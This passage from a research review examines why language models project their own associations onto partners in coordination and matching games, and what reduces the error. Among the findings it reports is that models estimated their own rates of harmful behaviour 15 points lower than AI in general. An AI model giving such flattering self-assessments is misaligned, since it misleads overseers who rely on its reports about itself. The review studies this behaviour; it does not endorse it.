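Zhang's models usually said correctly that a character couldn't understand a conversation, but then had the character repeat it. Okcu and colleagues give three small examples from the grid in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. If the same thing happens in matching games, a model would describe its partner accurately when asked but still choose as though the partner shared its association.

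Research on the computations inside language models suggests that models represent other people's beliefs separately from what the models themselves know. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tested two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, on stories in which a character believes something false. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could distinguish the character's belief from the reader's knowledge. The survey also describes work by Bortoletto and colleagues, who found that models represent the all-knowing view fairly stably, but that their representation of someone else's belief changes with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter.

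*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) explains how Llama-3-70B-Instruct keeps track of characters' beliefs. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill an opaque container with a different drink. The model tags each character, container and drink as first or second, and stores the three matching tags together at the word for the drink. When a question names a character and a container, the model looks up their tags and answers with the drink stored with them. If the story says that one character can see what the other does, a further tag lets the model add those actions to the observer's beliefs.

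To check this, the researchers copied internal activity from one story into another. Copying the tag changed the answer from coffee to beer, as their account predicted, even though beer wasn't the right answer in either story. So the tags affect the answer. But the researchers used only stories the model had answered correctly, so they didn't examine what goes wrong when it fails.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) did look at failures, using an AI system to design and run the experiments. They told Pythia-1B, a very small model, that someone holds a false belief, then asked either for the fact or for what the person believes. Different attention heads (components that move information between words) mattered for the two questions. Switching off one head cut accuracy about the person's belief from 86% to 34%. Switching off the heads that supported the factual answer raised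 that accuracy to 100%.

That second result is the closest anyone has come to observing egocentric projection inside a model, because the errors about the other person disappeared once the model's own knowledge stopped interfering. It also suggests that a model can make such errors even when it represents the other person's view. But Pythia-1B is far weaker than the models tested in matching games, and the prompts stated the other person's belief outright, which matching games never do.

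There is also evidence that the gap between stated and used beliefs is small in better models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that a single degree of belief, inferred from a highly capable model's outputs, usefully predicts its responses to new prompts. Most of Zhang's proprietary models had low leak rates, which is consistent with this finding. Unused knowledge also can't explain the negotiation results, because the stated belief was itself distorted.

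### A general picture of AI systems

To take advantage of playing with a copy, a model has to know how it behaves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models do in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. They then had each model predict its own rates. The 12 model entries came from six labs and included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

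The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A perfect predictor would score close to 1, and one that couldn't distinguish riskier situations from safer ones would score about 0.

| What the models saw | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
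| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI systems in general. When a model could see the exact questions, its answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The average behaviour of the other models was a much better predictor, correlating at 0.53 with the model's own behaviour. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering. When models saw only a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 points lower than those of AI in general.

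Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. This would explain why GPT-5.2 gained nothing from an identical partner, since it had no special information about how that partner would read the light. It also predicts that a model will say much the same about itself, a copy and any other AI system. Such a model would misjudge its partner by relying on a stereotype of AI rather than on its own associations.

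The study concerns rates of behaviour across many situations, though, while a matching game requires one answer. Blandfort and Pawar think the two may differ, because a model computes a single answer when it reads the question, but no single computation contains its overall rate of giving in to objections. A model might be able to predict that it would say 1979 but not how often it would give in.

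It isn't clear what a model counts as itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), GPT-4o paired the names GPT and Gemini with good and bad words. Through the developer interface, where the prompt didn't say which model it was, it favoured GPT in 53% of pairings, about chance. This rose to 94% when the prompt said it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when the prompt said it was Gemini.

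*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Tran, 2026) found that 13 of 25 open-weight models internally mark messages in their own conversational role, even if something else wrote the text. So "self" may often mean a role or name that the prompt supplies. Neither study measured projection, but they suggest an easy test. Grok 4 answered "Grok" when it had to match other models' answers for "an AI model". If its answer changed when the prompt said it was Claude, the association would come from the assigned name.

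### Answers that models share but people don't

Training may explain where the associations come from. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared them using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most wrote that time is a river.

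Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are weaker evidence of convergence than they appear. Responses to the same request resemble each other even when they express different ideas, and 20–32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But Jiang and colleagues collected no human responses, so their study doesn't establish whether people's responses would have been more varied.

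*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided both problems by counting identical one-word answers and comparing them with people's. Parikh asked 105 models 96 questions, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The comparison is rough because the people were American students around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first on each list.

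A model that gives the same answer every time is at a disadvantage only if people favour a different one. Models and people shared a top answer in just 5 of the 14 categories with full human data. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, so two students would match at least 0.66² ≈ 44% of the time. The models named it in 2 of 820 answers, and no country made up more than 31% of their answers. A model and a student would therefore match at most about 0.31 × 0.34 ≈ 11% of the time, where 0.34 is the share of students who didn't name the United States.

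Parikh also used open models to find out when in training this happens. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the favourite of the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% when the developers trained it on example responses, and later stages changed it little. Before the training on example responses, the model already ranked this favourite above the other leading candidates in 68% of categories. Most of the associations therefore came from the original training text, and the example responses made the model give them as answers more often.

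*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that each model's responses became more alike between 2024 and 2026, but different models did not become more like one another. If this continues, copies of a model may match each other more easily, while different models may not. Narrow training explains why a model's associations might match those of its copies, or of other models, better than those of people, but not why the model would expect a person to share them.

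### Telling the explanations apart

In most matching games, a model's favourite answer is also the favourite of many other models, so several of these explanations predict the same choice. A better test would use a model that consistently favours an unusual answer. Parikh found that Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, while the usual answer is cheddar. In separate conversations, experimenters could ask it to predict a copy's answer, ask it to predict a different model's answer, and have it try to match a different model.

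| What Claude Fable 5 does | Prediction for a copy | Prediction for another model | Answer when matching another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on the partner's behalf | Gouda | Gouda | Gouda |
| Uses a general picture of AI systems | Cheddar | Cheddar | Cheddar |
| Knows the difference but doesn't use it | Gouda | Cheddar | Gouda |
| Predicts well and acts on it | Gouda | Cheddar | Cheddar |

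A model that chooses gouda first and explains it later could give the same answers as one that knows its partner would probably say cheddar but doesn't use that knowledge. Experimenters could tell the two apart by having the model write down its prediction of its partner's answer before it tries to match. A model that had simply chosen before thinking about its partner should then switch to cheddar, while one that can't use what it knows will predict cheddar and still answer gouda.

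## What reduces the error, and does more reasoning help?

A model that misjudges its partner needs better information about the partner, while one that judges correctly but doesn't act on that judgment may need a rule to follow or a prompt that leaves out what the partner can't know. Researchers have tried each of these, and have also given models more time to reason or let them test a strategy before using it.

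### Describing the partner

Aharon and colleagues added three kinds of advice to their matching questions. In the "saliency" prompt, they recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. In the "all-features" prompt, they described four properties that make an option stand out and told the model which to prefer, starting with uniqueness. In the "culture" prompt, they told the model that it was in Nottingham or Amsterdam and should choose as a person from there would. The table gives the average NCI for the Llama models first, then for the Qwen models.

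| Questions and task | No advice | Saliency | All-features | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 2.02 / 1.77 | 2.83 / 2.30 | 2.23 / 1.90 | 2.34 / 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.79 / 1.82 | 2.56 / 2.08 | 2.06 / 1.98 | 2.58 / 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 2.24 / 1.92 | 2.39 / 2.17 | 2.17 / 2.08 | 2.59 / 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 2.21 / 1.99 | 2.24 / 2.02 | 1.87 / 1.74 | 2.48 / 2.47 |
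| Nottingham, guess | 2.01 / 2.11 | 1.94 / 2.00 | 2.07 / 1.78 | 2.47 / 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.50 / 2.14 | 2.29 / 1.69 | 2.05 / 1.77 | 2.66 / 2.31 |

Only the culture prompt increased agreement in every row. In the guess and coordinate tasks, it also replaced the LLM partner with a person, so either change could explain the improvement. But agreement also rose in the pick version, which mentions no partner. In three of the four comparisons, it rose more when the models were picking than when they were trying to match. Giving the models the same persona is apparently enough to make their answers more alike, whether or not the prompt mentions a partner.

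More agreement among models also doesn't mean more agreement with people. On the question where at least 70% of people had chosen Florida, the culture prompt didn't help. The saliency prompt raised the models' NCI to 2.86 when they had to match, close to the human score of 2.88, but the models favoured Ontario, which would match a person at most 30% of the time. On the prizes question, the same prompt led models to favour winning nothing, which almost no one trying to match had chosen.

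A better test is to mix the models' answers with people's. The table shows how much the human NCI in the coordinate task changed when Aharon and colleagues added GPT-oss-120B's answers. The last row gives the change expected from adding players who choose at random.

| Advice to GPT-oss-120B | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| Saliency | +0.01 | −1.04 |
| All-features | −0.06 | −0.66 |
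| Culture | −0.09 | −0.49 |
| Random players instead | −0.64 | −0.89 |

The saliency prompt worked best in Amsterdam and did worse than random play in Nottingham. This fits how people played, since Dutch participants tended to choose the odd one out, while English participants more often chose something famous. Advice to choose the odd one out is therefore implicitly advice about a particular kind of partner.

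The culture prompt helped in both cities, but not enough. If GPT-oss-120B agreed with itself about as often as Llama and Qwen did, both with and without this prompt, it would match a person from Nottingham about 21% of the time with the prompt and about 7% without it. Two people from Nottingham matched about 44% of the time.

Asking a model to anticipate its partner's moves had a modest effect in the game of dividing discs on a board. The instruction raised the average combined score of GPT-oss-20B and a student from 47 points to 51. GPT-oss-120B's total rose only from 61 to 62. The list of four properties lowered GPT-oss-20B's total to 37.

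Aharon and colleagues also had a model predict where 65 missing hikers had been found, using a map centred on each hiker's starting point. The best of four prompts about how people move and what attracts them reduced the average error by only 11 metres. GPT-5.5, which was given the answers, classified 36 of the locations as near a salient feature. In those cases the error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres, but searchers wouldn't know in advance which cases those were.

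### Ruling out arbitrary conventions

Hayler and colleagues tried a general principle, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, that doesn't depend on who the partner is. They imagine independent developers agreeing to put the same definition in their agents' prompts. The version they wrote by hand told the model to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and to check whether another convention would work just as well or whether the players could swap roles.

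In Cat and Dog, this rules out the light, because "on means dog" would work as well as "on means cat". Four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played five games in each of the 16 possible pairings. They averaged 3.3 points without advice and 4.3 after seeing examples of good play from three other games. With the definition, every pair scored 5 in every game.

With the definition, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast also failed less often in six of nine games, and copies of GPT-5.2 did in five. Average scores improved less consistently. The table shows the figures for six of the games before and after adding the definition.

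| Game | Grok failures | Grok score | GPT-5.2 failures | GPT-5.2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | −0.75 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 4% → 0% | 95.8 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 7.38 → 8.22 | 10% → 18% | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% → 3% | 7.80 → 7.78 | 20% → 13% | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.7 → −15.9 | 10% → 10% | −13.0 → −13.7 |
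| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 22% → 16% | 0.78 → 0.84 |

In the ten-round game, players can pay to reveal the answer once and then use what they learn to settle on a code. When given the definition, both models instead paid in every round, which earns 50 points out of 100. Hayler and colleagues count only scores of 49.5 or less as failures, so the failure rate fell to zero even though the models gave up between 33 and 46 points. GPT-5.2's average score fell in six of the nine games, though some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

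Brittle Bridge shows another drawback. Two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, so one must go first. It doesn't matter which one, so the choice is arbitrary by the definition. Grok's average score improved greatly because there were fewer collapses, each of which carries a 1,000-point penalty, but its players now often stood waiting for each other.

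The results for programs were just as mixed. When different models' programs played Cat and Dog together, the definition raised their average from −0.51 to 4.46. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, it lowered the average from 9.53 to 7.10 because the programs stopped relying on the link between A and 1, even though their partners shared it. The definition reduces projection by making models distrust their associations in general, without helping them work out which ones a partner shares.

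It also doesn't recommend an answer to the five-years question. Any of the five years would work if both players chose it, so the choice is arbitrary and there is no safe option. The Matrix Game is the most similar of the nine, because its two players choose a row and a column simultaneously and also have no safe choice. The definition helped copies of Grok in that game but lowered the average for different models' programs from 0.93 to 0.73.

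Hayler and colleagues also searched automatically for a better definition. GPT-5.4 proposed candidates, and the search favoured those that made separately written Grok programs more compatible in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The result is a single sentence that discourages actions that work only if the partner infers "one specific unstated rationale" and favours those that make sense under several interpretations. It helped Grok more than the handwritten definition did and brought modest gains between different models, but neither definition raised scores in the small version of Hanabi.

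The learned definition could be more useful in matching games. Choosing 1979 makes sense only if the partner thinks of primes, whereas someone might choose 2000 because it is round, far from the other numbers or associated with the new millennium. Nobody seems to have tested whether the definition leads models to choose 2000 instead of 1979.

### Leaving out what the partner doesn't know

If the error comes from private information in the prompt, the simplest remedy is to remove that information. In the role-playing scenes, where the system already records what each character can perceive, Zhang replaced every hidden event with what the character could still observe. For example, if Alex hid something out of the character's sight, Zhang told the model only that Alex seemed to put something away.

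When Zhang replaced the hidden events, the average leak across the 11 open-weight models fell from 60.7 points to zero. The characters still passed on what they were allowed to know, and the hidden facts no longer affected where they searched. Deleting the hidden events also stopped the leak in the four models tested, but characters then mentioned the observable part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% with replacement.

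Having the model filter its own information was less reliable. When Zhang told models to list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list, leaks fell by 65% on average. This worked well for models that made accurate lists, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for speech in an unknown language. Other models filtered too much. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, withheld Japanese speech even from characters who understood Japanese. Adding a rule that the character knew only what it could perceive and understand lowered the leak rate by about 20 percentage points, from over 80%.

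The same remedy would work for a private note about a ship that sailed in 1979. An experimenter could start a new conversation without the note and ask the model what its partner will choose. But the experimenter can't filter out the fact that 1979 is prime, because it follows from the list both players see. The model has to identify that fact and then estimate how likely the partner is to do the same.

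### More time to reason

Aharon and colleagues found no clear evidence that GPT-oss coordinated better when they raised its reasoning setting, and sometimes the model did worse. With the culture prompt and high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from a list of five years because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year. It also chose red, the club's colour, from a list of colours.

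Unlike choosing 1979 because it is prime, this choice relied on a fact about the partner's city, so the mistake looks more like a wrong stereotype than a private association. But the answer still fails to match the common one, since most people asked to guess someone else's choice said 2000. With more reasoning, the model produced a more elaborate argument for an answer that few people would think of.

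In Cat and Dog, the effect of more reasoning depends on the model. GPT-5 mini's average with a copy fell from 3.2 points at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues attribute this to the model more often imagining that it shares a convention with its partner. They report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its averages of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4 at low, medium and high effort are too imprecise to show a trend. With the handwritten definition, GPT-5 mini did slightly better with more reasoning, rising from 4.5 to 4.9.

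Newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned more:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

The change in Claude Opus 5 is too large to be due to chance, so reasoning can help. But reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reasoning also had uneven effects on leaks. When Zhang raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's effort from low to high, its leak rate for speech in an unknown language fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points, and it still passed on everything the character could understand. When Zhang turned reasoning on in seven open-weight models, their average leak rate for speech in an unknown language did not improve, and GLM-4.7-Flash's rose from 63 to 89. For inaudible speech, their average leak rate fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B's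 fell from 73 to 18.

The difference may arise because the role-playing prompt contains the information needed to answer correctly. It states what the character can hear and understand, and a model that thinks longer has more chances to apply this. In Cat and Dog, a model can work out from the payoffs alone that the light is a poor bet unless the partner is very likely to understand it. In a matching question, it can't do a similar calculation without knowing how its partners choose, and reasoning can't supply that information.

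### Letting a model test its strategy

The most impressive results come from a study Chirra and colleagues published on 30 November 2026. They had coding agents (language models with tools for writing and running programs) write programs to play three cooperative games. Each run lasted up to two hours. The agent could play its program against itself and revise it, but couldn't see its future partners or their programs. The researchers told it to make its program work with partners written independently, and not to rely on a private convention that works only when both players use the same program.

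In Overcooked V2, two cooks prepare dishes together, but often only one can see the recipe. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In Yokai, players secretly look at face-down cards and move them into groups of the same colour. The table shows average scores when programs from separate runs of the same model played together, alongside those of the best earlier method the researchers report.

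| Game | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, showing by cooking, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Overcooked V2, showing by cooking, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Overcooked V2, recipe button, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Overcooked V2, recipe button, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Overcooked V2, learning signals, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Overcooked V2, learning signals, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
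| Yokai, 9 cards | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Yokai, 16 cards | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

One of these two models has the highest score in every row except the first, where Claude Opus 5 scored 197. In 25 games of nine-card Yokai with imperfect memory, pairs of people averaged 5.7. Programs written by different models also worked well together, beating the best earlier cross-play score in every version of Overcooked V2 and Yokai tested.

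Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain this. Claude Fable 5.1 could name all six Overcooked V2 layouts, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any. Both also did well on two new layouts, where Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77, while a standard method that learns by playing itself averaged 31 and 36 with separately trained partners.

These results show that language models can write programs that coordinate with strangers. Hayler and colleagues had found such programs failing in very simple games, and specialists expected Overcooked V2 to require new algorithms, but better models were enough. Writing its program in one attempt, without testing it, GPT-6 Astra beat the best earlier method in nine of ten settings. Testing improved on a single attempt in 25 of 30 comparisons across three models, but it couldn't make up for a weak model. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged only 8 and 4 on the two layouts where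 players have to learn each other's signals.

The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues told the agents only to do well when paired with themselves, the performance of more capable models' programs dropped more with an independently written partner. So stronger models are also better at inventing private conventions, but they avoid them when they have a reason to.

Some strategies address egocentric projection. Claude Fable 5.1 built alternative partners and tested its program against them, which could reveal whether the program depended on its partner working the same way. On the layouts with a recipe button, a cook who knows the recipe can give up 5 points to show it to the other cook, much like removing the wall in Cat and Dog. GPT-6 Astra's programs used the button and scored almost as well with a stranger as with themselves, averaging 137 and 138 respectively on the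 simple layout.

These models may still project in one-shot choices, even if their programs score well with one another. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs averaged 129 together on that same layout, far above any earlier method, but when the model chose a single move in Cat and Dog, it almost always bet on the light.

Playing against oneself can't reveal a bad choice in a matching game either, because a program that always chose 1979 would match itself every time. The agent would have to imagine a different partner, as Claude Fable 5.1 did, and would still need to know which year such a partner favours. The study includes no matching questions and no games with live human partners.

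### Writing down the convention

The third game, the full version of Hanabi, comes closest to testing coordination with people. Without advice, the agents' programs averaged about 19 points out of 25 with one another, well below the 24 of the best earlier methods. But those methods scored at most 5.6 with a bot that follows conventions common among human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with this bot, and 20.3 when Chirra and colleagues gave the model a written description of the bot's conventions. The bot scored 21.1 with a copy of itself.

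A written convention helps only when the partner follows it and the model can apply it. The same description didn't improve Fable's score with bots trained on human games (19.3 before, 18.2 after). GPT-5.5 did somewhat better with the convention-following bot after reading the description, but its programs became less compatible with one another (13.0 before, 7.4 after).

### Learning from earlier rounds

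When players meet more than once, they can observe their partner instead of guessing. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast did badly in Cat and Dog, but averaged 95.8 out of 100 over ten rounds of the similar signalling game. That is close to the 95 they would earn by revealing the answer once and signalling correctly from then on.

Feedback helps only players that respond to it. In the same ten-round game, different models' programs did badly when paired, partly because some kept using their initial code even when it repeatedly failed. GPT-6 Astra's programs for Overcooked V2 adapted instead. On one layout, the cook who knows the recipe watches which ingredient the other adds after each signal, repeats the signals that worked and tries new ones when nothing happens. One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs starts with 17 possible explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that the partner isn't sending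 any useful signal, and updates them after each delivery.

Players can also adjust too much. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, two players have ten chances to choose the same one of five levers, and each sees the levers numbered differently. Suppose each can see which lever the other just chose. After a mismatch, they will match next time if one stays and the other switches, but not if both switch. If each tosses a coin until they match and then sticks with that lever, they match on average

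10 − 0.8 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) ≈ 8.4 times.

Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 7.2 matches, and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.1. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged only 2.3 when paired with themselves, close to the 2 expected if both players always switch to the other's last choice.
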